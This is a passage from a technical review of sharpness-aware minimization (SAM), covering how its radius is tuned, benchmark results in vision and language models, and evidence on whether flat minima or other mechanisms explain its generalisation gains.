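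Other regularisers can change the best radius too. When Chen and colleagues added strong augmentation, the best radius fell from 0.2 to 0.05 for the transformer and from 0.6 to 0.2 for the Mixer. Label smoothing might shift it similarly, because it changes the gradients that SAM uses to compute its perturbation. A network trained with a large radius and strong smoothing may also be underconfident, even if each setting would be right on its own.

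Poor tuning can hide much of SAM's benefit. With the default radius of 0.05, SAM added 2.9 points to the transformer and 3.1 to the Mixer, compared with 5.3 and 11.0 at the best radius. A poorly tuned baseline can also exaggerate the benefit. The table shows how this might affect results on CIFAR-100.

| Study | Network | Tuning of learning rate and weight decay | SGD | SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
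| Foret and colleagues | WideResNet | before adding SAM | 81.2% | 83.5% | 2.3 |
| Chen and Zhou | ResNet-18 | for SAM, then reused for SGD | 78.55% | 80.93% | 2.4 |

Chen and Zhou chose these settings to give SAM its best performance, which may put SGD at a disadvantage. *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best settings for each optimiser. Its ResNet-18 reached 80.92% with SGD and 81.91% with SAM, a gain of only 1.0 point, and its SGD result matched Chen and Zhou's SAM result. The two studies also used different data augmentation, so tuning may not fully explain the difference, but the training settings clearly mattered as much as the optimiser.

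The comparison should also match the amount of computation. SAM computes twice as many gradients as standard training over the same number of epochs. The baseline should therefore also be trained for more epochs, using as much computation as SAM and a learning-rate schedule stretched to fit, and the shorter run should be kept if it works better. SAM also needs a larger hyperparameter search. Three decay strengths and three smoothing strengths make nine combinations for standard training, and testing four radii with each makes 36 for SAM. An equally large search for the baseline could include more learning rates or augmentations.

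### Vision results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still favour SAM for convolutional networks, though most give each method the same number of epochs, not the same amount of computation. In *Stabilizing Sharpness-Aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SGD and reused those values for SAM, which should favour SGD. SAM still added 0.6 to 0.9 points for five networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. Fu and colleagues found gains of 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Both studies trained every method for 200 epochs.

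On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that SAM raised ResNet-18 accuracy from 70.56% to 70.74% and ResNet-50 accuracy from 77.09% to 77.81%. Fu and colleagues report average accuracies for SGD and SAM that match these figures, and the two papers share an author, so it is safest to count them as one result.

Tan and colleagues also used two small vision transformers to compare ordinary SAM with the unnormalised version, whose perturbation shrinks with the gradient. SAM's gains were again larger for the transformers than for the ResNets.

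| | AdamW | Ordinary SAM | Unnormalised SAM | Stable SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32 | 65.42% | 67.42% | 69.98% | 71.15% |
| ViT-S/16 | 72.25% | 73.81% | 76.88% | 77.41% |

Stable SAM, the paper's method, starts from the unnormalised version and rescales the gradient at the shifted point to the length of the original gradient. This keeps the update from becoming too large where the loss rises steeply. The method made little difference to the ResNets.

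The gap between ordinary and unnormalised SAM is surprising, since the two usually perform about equally well. Tan and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 for both, but the best radius differs between the two versions, so tuning each separately might narrow the gap.

SAM doesn't help every transformer. Fu and colleagues trained two small transformers on CIFAR-10, with and without CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. For the version with small patches, SAM scored 78.32% without CutMix and 86.26% with it, slightly below Adam's 78.50% and 86.30%. For the version with larger patches, SAM added 0.4 points without CutMix and 1.4 with it. The radius could be part of the reason, since Fu and colleagues list values up to 0.2 for their CIFAR search, while Chen and Zhou used 0.9 for a small transformer on CIFAR-100.

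The largest recent gain was in object detection, where a network finds and labels the objects in a picture. Fu and colleagues trained a detector from random weights on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. SAM raised its average precision, a score out of 100, from 22.2 to 27.5. The gain may not carry over to normal practice, because they used default settings rather than tuning each optimiser, and detectors usually start from pre-trained weights.

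### Language models

SAM's gains have been smaller in language models. Fu and colleagues trained T5-small, a text model, to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Test accuracy was 75.2% with Adam and 76.0% with SAM, but the standard deviations over three runs were 1.3 and 0.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

Tan and colleagues trained a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million weights on web text for about 600,000 steps. SAM reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, and stable SAM's was slightly lower still, but the improvements were smaller than in image classification. They ran each method only once and did not tune the radius. Training took about 16 days with SAM and 8 with AdamW, so AdamW could have run for twice as many steps in the same time.

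SAM may help less when a model is trained on most of its text only once, because the model can then hardly overfit. SAM's gains in vision also shrank as the training set grew. A developer with plenty of fresh text could instead use the extra computation SAM requires to train on more data.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, report a more basic problem. They found that SAM often made language models worse than standard training did, even with twice the computing budget. Their explanation splits the gradient into two factors:

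∇L(w) = J(w)ᵀ r(w),

where J(w) describes how each weight affects the network's outputs, and r(w) describes how those outputs affect the loss. For cross-entropy, r is the predicted probabilities minus the targets. SAM computes both factors at the shifted weights. In language models, most of its effect comes from the change in r. SAM can then reduce the measured sharpness by adjusting the general statistics of the logits, without making the function itself less sensitive to its weights.

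Their variant, Functional-SAM, takes J from the shifted weights but keeps r from the original ones. In the two-weight model with output w₁w₂ and target 1, the error r at w = (2, 0.6) is 0.2 and the ordinary gradient is (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, SAM shifts the weights to about (2.03, 0.70), where the error is 0.41 and the gradient is (0.29, 0.83). Functional-SAM's gradient is (0.14, 0.41). Nearly all of SAM's change to the gradient in this example comes from the larger error, which Functional-SAM doesn't use.

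Functional-SAM did better than both AdamW and ordinary SAM over the same number of steps, including in models with around a billion weights. Rescaling the perturbation separately for each weight also helped, and combining the two changes helped further. But Functional-SAM needs two gradients per step, so these results don't show that it beats AdamW with equal computation. Singh and colleagues' poor results for ordinary SAM conflict with Tan and colleagues' single run, in which it beat AdamW. Singh and colleagues' results are more reliable because they tested more model sizes and training lengths.

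### Where SAM is used

Most published work with SAM is still in computer vision. Chen and colleagues released their SAM-trained transformers and Mixers. Fu and colleagues also tested SAM and its variants on outlining skin lesions in medical images. In language, Chen and Zhou cite a 2025 study that uses SAM in unlearning, to make it harder for a model to relearn information that its developers have removed. These research uses are little evidence of how often companies train their commercial models with SAM.

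## Is flatness the reason SAM generalises better?

Flatness is at best part of the reason. SAM usually lowers sharpness, and flatter networks often generalise better than sharper ones trained in nearly the same way. But SAM can flatten the minimum without improving test accuracy, and one version improves accuracy while leaving the network sharper than SGD does.

### The bound behind SAM

The theoretical case rests on the generalisation bound that Foret and colleagues used to motivate SAM. For a network with k weights and n training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

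expected loss on new data ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + √[ (k log(1 + c‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 log(n/δ) + a smaller term) / (n − 1) ],

where c is close to 1 for a large network. The first part is what SAM tries to minimise, and the second grows with the length of the weight vector relative to ρ.

Foret and colleagues start their proof by assuming that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the expected loss on new data. They expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for arbitrary weights. They then use a standard result on randomised predictors, which shows that the average loss on new data under this noise is at most the average training loss under the same noise plus the square-root term. Finally, because the noise almost always moves the weights by less than ρ, they replace the average training loss with the maximum training loss within distance ρ of the weights.

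The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for networks of realistic size. For a WideResNet with 36.5 million weights trained on the 50,000 CIFAR images, the square-root term would be about 22 even if the weight vector had a norm of at most ρ. That is far above the largest loss the proof allows, which is 1.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that SAM's generalisation bound does not rank training methods correctly, which even a loose bound could do. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random perturbations, with one worst-case perturbation for the whole training set (n-SAM), and with a separate worst-case perturbation for each group of 128 examples. The bound's derivation supports the first two methods, but only the third improved generalisation much. Extending the bound to groups of 128 would replace the worst average loss in its first part with the average of the groups'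 worst losses, which is at least as large. The extended bound would therefore predict the poorest generalisation for the third method.

The other argument for flatness is that sharpness correlates with generalisation. Jiang and colleagues compared 40 complexity measures in 2019, and according to Foret and colleagues, a measure based on sharpness had the highest correlation. Foret and colleagues also found that sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better when measured over smaller groups of examples. This matches SAM, which also works better with small groups.

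### Small groups and large batches

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two explanations for why small groups help. One is that a single uphill step finds the worst point more accurately for a small group. It does, but improving the accuracy by taking more steps barely changes the test error, so accuracy can't explain why small groups help.

Batch normalisation could also explain the benefit of small groups. SAM implementations often compute its means and variances over the same small groups of examples that share a perturbation, and the resulting noise can act as a regulariser. To test this, the researchers switched to group normalisation, which treats each example separately. With batches of 256, sharing each perturbation among 4 examples instead of 256 still clearly improved generalisation. They conclude that the benefit probably comes from the small-group objective itself, which leads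 training to better solutions.

Sharpness does not fully capture SAM's generalisation benefit, even when measured over groups of 128 examples. On CIFAR-10, SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than SGD with batches of 128, but had a higher test error (6.80% compared with 6.17%). On CIFAR-100, the errors were 28.31% and 25.06% respectively. All these networks had zero training error and used the same weight decay. When SAM and SGD used the same batch size, SAM's solution was both flatter and more accurate. A flatter minimum therefore does not always generalise better, but flatness may still explain SAM's gain at a given batch size.

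Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this more directly by changing ρ at a fixed batch size. They trained a VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100, a larger ρ lowered λmax and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, a larger ρ still lowered λmax, but test accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell.

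Similar mismatches between λmax and accuracy appeared without SAM. With large batches, raising the learning rate lowered λmax but, beyond some point, did not improve accuracy. Very strong dropout lowered λmax and made accuracy worse. Batch normalisation improved accuracy without consistently lowering λmax.

λmax may be the wrong measure of flatness. The large-batch runs were close to n-SAM if, as seems likely, each batch of 5,000 shared one perturbation. In theory, n-SAM lowers λmax but 1-SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian, so a lower trace might explain SAM's gain with small batches. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for the trace.

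### Rescaling the weights

A deeper problem is that sharpness can change when the network's function does not. Dinh and colleagues pointed this out in 2017 for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs as they are. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can change the sharpness, but it leaves every output unchanged.

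The smallest two-layer network has one hidden unit and the output w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). For positive w₁, this equals w₁w₂ · ReLU(x), so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both settings fit it exactly, but λmax = w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. The second setting is about 50 times sharper, but the two generalise equally well because they produce the same output for every input.

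Low sharpness in this sense is therefore not necessary for good generalisation. It could still be a useful guide if training rarely reaches such unevenly scaled weights. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, notes that nobody concludes gradient descent is useless even though rescaling also changes the gradient's size and direction.

Kwon and colleagues responded in 2021 with adaptive SAM, which limits each weight's change relative to its size. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give its perturbation as

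ε = ρT²g/‖Tg‖,

where g is the gradient and T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight plus a small constant. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.05, ordinary SAM starting just above the exact fit raises the output from about 1 to 1.07 at (1, 1) but to 1.5 at (10, 0.1). Adaptive SAM increases every weight by about 3.5% at both settings, so the output rises to 1.07 in each case. (These figures ignore the small constant.)

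Adaptive SAM answers the rescaling objection, but it is not reliably more accurate than ordinary SAM. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Vlaar and colleagues, 2023) reports one ImageNet comparison in which a ResNet-50 reached 77.65% accuracy with both methods. Across the paper's experiments, perturbations that are less sensitive to rescaling had no consistent advantage.

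### Does sharpness predict test error?

The early evidence for a correlation between flatness and generalisation came mostly from small image datasets and convolutional networks. Dziugaite and colleagues also objected in 2020 that the scoring method used by Jiang and colleagues can hide cases where a measure fails to predict generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with transformers, larger datasets and adaptive sharpness.

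With cross-entropy loss, adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. The researchers therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of scale.

They looked for two patterns. Either sharpness and test error should rise together, or at least the flattest networks should generalise well. Neither pattern held in any of their main comparisons:

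| Networks compared | What varied between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | weight decay, augmentation, dropout and other settings | correlation with test error near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, weight decay, label smoothing and other settings | no useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models worse on altered images |
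| 50 BERT language models | random seed only | correlation no higher than 0.04 |

The BERT result is especially hard to attribute to differences in training. The models' error rates on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not predict which models would do well.

They then returned to CIFAR-10, with 200 ResNets and 200 small transformers. They kept only networks with at most 1% training error, so that sharpness would mainly reflect curvature. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets that used the same augmentation and mixup settings. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure. For the transformers, it was −0.68 with unadjusted logits.

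Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate than with test error, and higher learning rates gave flatter solutions. Flatness can therefore correlate with either better or worse generalisation, depending on how the learning rate affects the network. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so the flatter network generalises better. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage useful pretrained features, so the flatter network does worse on unusual images.

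Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. They analyse a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, adaptive sharpness averaged over random directions equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while adaptive sharpness in the worst direction equals the largest absolute value. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a sum of 1.5 and a maximum of 0.5. The first solution is therefore flatter on average, but the second is flatter in the worst direction. A small sum is the better guide to generalisation when only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is better when many inputs matter equally.

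These results are strong evidence against using sharpness to compare networks trained in different ways. They are weaker evidence that flatness isn't why SAM generalises better, because varying other training settings can hide a benefit that SAM gets from lowering sharpness when those settings are fixed.

### Weight decay can make solutions sharper

Granziol found that weight decay can produce sharper networks with cross-entropy loss, which is evidence against flatness being the general reason that regularisers work. In logistic regression on MNIST, increasing weight decay from 0 to 0.0005 raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and sharpness (λmax) from 12.3 to 15.8. The loss in this model has no separate sharp and flat minima, so the result can't come from reaching a different minimum.

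Deeper networks showed much larger differences. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised validation accuracy from 73.12% to 77.36%, while a measure of overall curvature became 60 times larger. Training accuracy was at least 99.89% with and without weight decay. For a WideResNet, weight decay added more than 5 points of validation accuracy and made λmax almost 30 times larger.

Cross-entropy becomes flat when a network is very confident. With two classes and a single weight w, the loss on a correctly classified example can be log(1 + e^(−w)). Its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is 0.0066 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, so doubling the weight from 5 to 10 makes the loss almost 150 times flatter without changing any classification. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller and the network less confident, so the loss stays more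 curved.

With squared loss, weight decay can instead lower sharpness. In the two-weight model, for example, it favours the flattest fit, as SAM does. Its effect on sharpness therefore depends on the loss function, and also on whether the network has normalisation layers.

SAM's flatter solutions do not seem to come from overconfidence. In Chen and colleagues' vision transformer, SAM lowered the curvature but raised the training loss, which greater confidence should have lowered. Granziol's results show that curvature is a poor general indicator of generalisation, but SAM could still benefit from a different kind of flatness.

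### Flattest solutions that fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, ask whether the flattest network that fits the training data exactly must generalise. They use 1-SAM to train small ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which should lower the trace of the Hessian, their measure of sharpness. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two, so the rest are irrelevant.

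| Network | Does every flattest exact fit generalise? | Does SAM generalise in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms in the hidden layer | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

(The proof for batch normalisation covers solutions very close to the flattest and needs a special training set, but SAM also succeeded on an ordinary one.)

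In networks without biases, the flattest fits generalise once the number of training examples is slightly more than proportional to d. In the proof, a low trace keeps the weights small, which limits how well these networks can fit random labels. Flatness therefore helps here by restricting capacity, which is also the textbook explanation of how weight decay helps. At least in this network, that counts against the claim that SAM improves generalisation without restricting capacity. Gradient descent with weight decay also generalised perfectly on this task.

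Biases make a different kind of solution possible. A bias sets the threshold at which a hidden unit becomes active, so the network can assign each training example a unit that is active only for that example. Such a network outputs the right answer for every training example and zero for everything else. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it has learned the answers for 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

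Measured by the trace, this memorising network is as flat as any exact fit can be. At an exact fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and for d = 30 it can't be lower than about 22.3. Both the memorising network and a simple network with four active units that computes the correct product for every input reach this minimum, so minimising the trace doesn't favour either one.

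In the experiments, SAM reached much lower sharpness than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. Greater flatness therefore did not lead to better generalisation here.

With simplified layer normalisation, a memorising network can again be among the flattest, but SAM generalised almost perfectly. It still did when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights and biases, so that SAM could not lower sharpness by making them larger. Something other than the final sharpness must have led SAM to the generalising solution.

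The paper uses squared loss for most of its analysis, but reports that the results also hold for logistic loss with label smoothing. The networks and the task are far simpler than those used in practice, but the examples still refute the general claim that the flattest solutions must generalise.

### Perturbing only the normalisation layers

Müller and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ordinary image classifiers. A normalisation layer normalises its input, then multiplies it by a trainable scale and adds a trainable shift. The researchers changed SAM so that its uphill step moved only these scales and shifts, which are usually less than 0.1% of the network's weights. The update that followed still changed all the weights.

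The table shows their results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Sharpness here is the rise in loss when every weight can change in proportion to its size, after adjusting for the scale of the logits.

| | SGD | SAM, all weights perturbed | SAM, only normalisation layers perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 80.71% | 83.11% | 84.19% |
| Sharpness | 0.201 | 0.139 | 0.296 |

Perturbing only the normalisation layers gave the highest accuracy and the sharpest solution. This solution was also sharper than ordinary SAM's on most of the other sharpness measures tested.

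Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen weights gave an accuracy of 80.97%, hardly better than SGD, so the gain did not come simply from perturbing fewer weights. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 66.89% without SAM, 71.47% with ordinary SAM and 71.37% when only the normalisation layers were perturbed. The restricted version therefore kept essentially all of SAM's benefit on that task but did not add to it.

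This is the best evidence here that SAM can help without lowering overall sharpness. It doesn't rule out every explanation based on flatness, because the restricted version still favours weights where changing the normalisation layers' scales and shifts barely raises the loss. Flatness in those few directions may matter even if the loss becomes steeper in others. Testing this would require measuring sharpness separately for the normalisation layers and for the rest of the network.

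### What role is left for flatness?

Recent theory does not support the general claim that flatter minima generalise better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) studies convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one. It proves that a sharpness-aware form of gradient descent can reach a flat minimum that generalises strictly worse than the solutions of ordinary gradient descent or SGD. It also proves that SAM itself can end at a minimum that is not flat and generalises poorly. These specially constructed worst cases rule out a guarantee that covers every convex problem, but they do not predict what SAM will do on ImageNet.

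*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that the size of the weights may explain why flatness sometimes correlates with generalisation. This explanation fits the network without biases, where flatness helps by keeping the weights small. It fits Chen and colleagues' transformer less well, because SAM improved that network's accuracy while increasing the norm of its weights.

Some researchers still link flatness to generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that researchers have again used measures unaffected by rescaling to support this link. Ting Han and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*, which *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites. Any such claim has to use a measure that rescaling can't change, because the weights (10, 0.1) are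 sharp by the ordinary measure but generalise exactly as well as (1, 1).

Flatness may still cause part of SAM's gain in some networks, perhaps through curvature in particular directions or on individual examples. It also motivated SAM, a training method that works, and it can help compare networks that share an architecture, a dataset and most training settings. But a low λmax does not reliably indicate that SAM has improved a network, so validation accuracy is a better guide than flatness for choosing ρ.

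## What else could explain the improvement?

SAM may favour some functions over others for reasons largely unrelated to the flatness of the final minimum. Researchers have argued that it leads to sparser solutions, fits correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, learns less of the noise in its inputs, and spreads learning over more features. A proof or experiment supports each argument in some setting, but none yet explains SAM's gains on ordinary image datasets with correct labels.

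### A bias towards sparse solutions

Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied a diagonal linear network, one of the simplest models in which SAM and gradient descent reach different exact fits. It is a linear model with the prediction β · x, but each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

All the weights start at the same positive value a, so every coefficient starts at zero. Woodworth and colleagues had shown in 2020 which exact fit gradient descent reaches with a squared loss and very small steps, provided that it does reach zero loss. It is the fit that minimises

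Σ a² q(βᵢ/a²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When a is large, minimising this sum is nearly the same as minimising the sum of the squared coefficients, which spreads the fit over many of them. When a is small, it is closer to minimising the sum of their absolute values, which favours sparse solutions, where most coefficients are near zero.

Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 2) and the target 2. Among the weights that fit it exactly, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares and (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values.

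| Starting weight a | Coefficients that gradient descent reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) |
| 0.05 | (0.049, 0.975) |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that SAM reaches the fit that gradient descent would have reached from smaller starting weights. Leaving out constant factors and terms of order ρ², the effective starting value for coefficient i is

a · exp(−ρ ∫ Aᵢ dt),

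where the integral runs over the whole of training. Let xⱼᵢ be the i-th input number of example j, and rⱼ the model's current error on that example. Then

- for n-SAM, Aᵢ is the square of the average of xⱼᵢrⱼ over the examples;
- for 1-SAM, Aᵢ is the average of the squares (xⱼᵢrⱼ)².

If xⱼᵢrⱼ is 1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, the square of the average is 0 but the average of the squares is 1. Separate perturbations then affect this coefficient, even though a shared one has no effect. For random inputs with many more dimensions than examples, Andriushchenko and Flammarion informally estimate that the exponent is about n times larger for 1-SAM. This would explain why small groups help, which the generalisation bound behind SAM does not explain.

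They also ran simulations with 20 examples and 30 coefficients, three of them non-zero. Every method reached zero training loss, and 1-SAM generalised best. n-SAM was only marginally better than gradient descent, even at the best radius found in a search. Similarly, when they fitted a ReLU network with 100 hidden units to 12 points on a line, SAM gave simpler curves through the same points.

In this model, SAM changes which exact fit training reaches without ruling any out. The theorem therefore supports the claim that SAM can help without limiting what a network can fit. But a preference for sparse solutions helps only if few inputs matter. The theorem also assumes a squared loss, very small steps and a perturbation that shrinks with the gradient.

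The theorem does not fit what happens in deep networks when SAM is used for only part of training. The exponent accumulates faster when errors are large, so SAM should have most of its effect early. In the diagonal network, the benefit remained after switching from SAM to gradient descent, and when 1-SAM was started after gradient descent had converged, it needed a radius of 10 instead of 0.175 to make a difference. But on CIFAR-100, using SAM for the first 70% of training gave no lasting benefit, so some other mechanism must act late in the training of deep networks.

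### Learning clean examples before wrong labels

SAM improves test accuracy most when some training labels are wrong. In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out that the final minimum can't explain these gains, because test accuracy peaks midway through training and then falls as the network fits the wrong labels. They instead study how SAM changes each example's gradient.

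With two classes, a label t of 1 or −1 and a network output f, the downhill step for one example is

−∇ℓ = t · σ(−tf) · ∇f, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Singh and colleagues used this split for language models. The error factor σ(−tf) is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, and ∇f is the Jacobian.

In a linear model f = w · x, the Jacobian is just x, which a change in the weights doesn't affect. SAM can therefore only change the error factor. In 1-SAM, the perturbation lowers the margin z = tf by C = ρ‖x‖, which multiplies the example's gradient by

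σ(−z + C)/σ(−z) = (1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(z−C)).

This multiplier increases with z, so SAM strengthens the gradients of well-fitted examples most. The table shows the case C = 1.

| Margin z | Error factor, SGD | Error factor, 1-SAM | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 |
| 6 (very confident) | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 2.71 |

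When most labels are right, the correctly labelled examples dominate the early updates and the model fits them first. Their gradients then shrink, and the wrongly labelled examples begin to dominate. SAM delays this by keeping the gradients of the fitted examples larger. Baek and colleagues confirmed this effect in a linear model with 1,000 inputs and 500 training examples, 40% of them wrongly labelled, where the best test accuracy during training rose with ρ.

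Weight decay has a similar effect in linear models, because smaller weights mean smaller margins and therefore more equal error factors. With a very large radius, every error factor approaches 1, so each 1-SAM update moves the weights along the average of tx over the examples. Ridge regression with a very strong penalty gives a solution in the same direction. In this simple setting, that direction approaches the best possible classifier as the training set grows.

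The reweighting also appears in deep networks, but it matters little there. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and tested versions of 1-SAM in which the perturbation affected only one part of the gradient. The table gives the best test accuracy each method reached during training.

| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| 1-SAM | 69.47% |
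| 1-SAM, perturbing only the Jacobian | 69.17% |
| 1-SAM, perturbing only the error factor | 54.13% |

Perturbing the Jacobian alone kept 98% of SAM's gain, while perturbing the error factor alone kept only about a tenth. The error-factor explanation, which is proven for linear models, therefore accounts for little of the gain in this network. Functional-SAM also perturbs only the Jacobian, so results from both label noise and language modelling suggest that the Jacobian is the important part of the gradient.

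The accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, partly because Baek and colleagues trained the networks without data augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, because 1-SAM has to process examples one at a time. They tuned the learning rate for SGD and reused it for SAM, so poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap.

### A penalty that fades as the network fits

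To see what perturbing the Jacobian does, Baek and colleagues analysed a linear network with two layers, f = v · Wx. The first layer turns the input x into the activations h = Wx, and the last layer combines them using the weights v. With only the Jacobian perturbed, the downhill step for the first layer becomes

σ(−tf) · (tv − (ρ/J)h)xᵀ, where J = √(‖h‖² + ‖x‖²‖v‖²).

Without the term containing ρ, this is the ordinary SGD step. The extra term, proportional to −hxᵀ, is the step that a penalty of ½‖h‖² would add. The update for the last layer also gains a term proportional to −v, as it would from a penalty of ½‖v‖². SAM therefore acts like SGD with a squared-norm penalty on the activations and the last-layer weights, though the strength of the penalty changes during training. Dividing by J makes the penalty behave more like one on the norms themselves than on their squares.

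They found the same pattern in the ResNet-18, where SAM substantially reduced the norms of the last hidden activations and the last-layer weights. They then added a penalty on both norms to SGD, leaving the activation norm unsquared. With wrong labels, this raised the best test accuracy to 60.8%, a gain about half as large as SAM's. With correct labels, the penalty added only about 1 point, compared with about 8 for SAM. The reduction in these norms therefore explains a good part of SAM's robustness to wrong labels but little of its benefit when the labels are correct.

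The penalty may help by keeping the outputs small. If an output stays between −3 and 3, the two-class loss on any example stays between about 0.05 and 3.05. Correctly labelled examples then keep some influence after the network has fitted them, and no wrongly labelled example can have a very large loss. Label smoothing also discourages large outputs, so this part of SAM's effect may overlap with those of both weight decay and label smoothing.

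These results weaken the claimed contrast between SAM and weight decay, because both can hold down the size of a network's weights or activations. However, the strength of SAM's penalty is proportional to the error factor, so it fades as the network fits an example, while the weight decay coefficient in these experiments stays at 0.0005 throughout. For example, take a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, equal weights, an input of 1 and ρ = 0.1. When the output is 1, SAM shrinks the last-layer weight as strongly as weight decay with λ = 0.019 would. When the output reaches 5, the equivalent λ is 0.0002. SAM can therefore slow the fitting of wrong labels and still allow the network to fit them in the end.

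The resemblance is also limited to certain layers. In the vision transformer that Xiangning Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained, SAM increased the total length of the weight vector. Baek and colleagues used weight decay in all their CIFAR-10 runs, so SAM added something that decay at that strength did not. They did not test whether stronger decay would close more of the gap.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) found a task on which SAM can't replace weight decay. It studied grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Networks trained with SAM alone became very flat but kept memorising. Networks trained with weight decay learned the rule with or without SAM, so on this task weight decay must do something that SAM's fading penalty does not. SAM sped up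 learning where grokking already occurred, until the radius became too large for SAM's linear approximation.

### Suppressing noise in the inputs

Besides wrong labels, noise can come from the images themselves, which contain backgrounds and other details that are irrelevant to the label. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Zixiang Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models this with inputs made of several patches. One patch contains a signal vector μ, whose sign gives the true class, and the others contain random noise. A fraction p of the labels is wrong, so no classifier can be expected to match more than a fraction 1 − p of the labels on new data.

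They prove that a two-layer convolutional ReLU network can reach a low training loss with either SGD or SAM, but that SGD needs a much stronger signal to generalise when the patches have many dimensions. If the number of training examples, the number of patches and the noise variance stay fixed, the signal length that SGD needs grows as d^(1/4), where d is the dimension of each patch. With a signal well below this threshold, SGD's test error is at least p + 0.1. SAM's threshold hardly grows with d, whereas SGD's would double if d rose from 1,000 to 16,000.

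SAM's small uphill step can switch off a unit that responds to the noise in a training example, so the update doesn't reinforce that response. This can happen because noise vectors are very long in high dimensions. If a noise vector has 10,000 entries, each with a variance of 1, its length is about 100. Moving a filter by 0.01 directly against this vector lowers the filter's response to it by 1, whereas the same move against a signal of length 5 lowers the response to the signal by only 0.05.

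Zixiang Chen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 20 training examples and up to 20,000 dimensions. SAM reached low test error over a much wider range of dimensions and signal strengths than gradient descent.

The theorem covers a run that starts with SAM, so that the network learns the signal before much of the noise, and then switches to SGD, which brings the training loss close to zero. It therefore does not require SAM to limit what the network can eventually fit. SAM's early effect lasts after the switch, as it does in the diagonal network, but it did not last on CIFAR-100.

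### Balancing features

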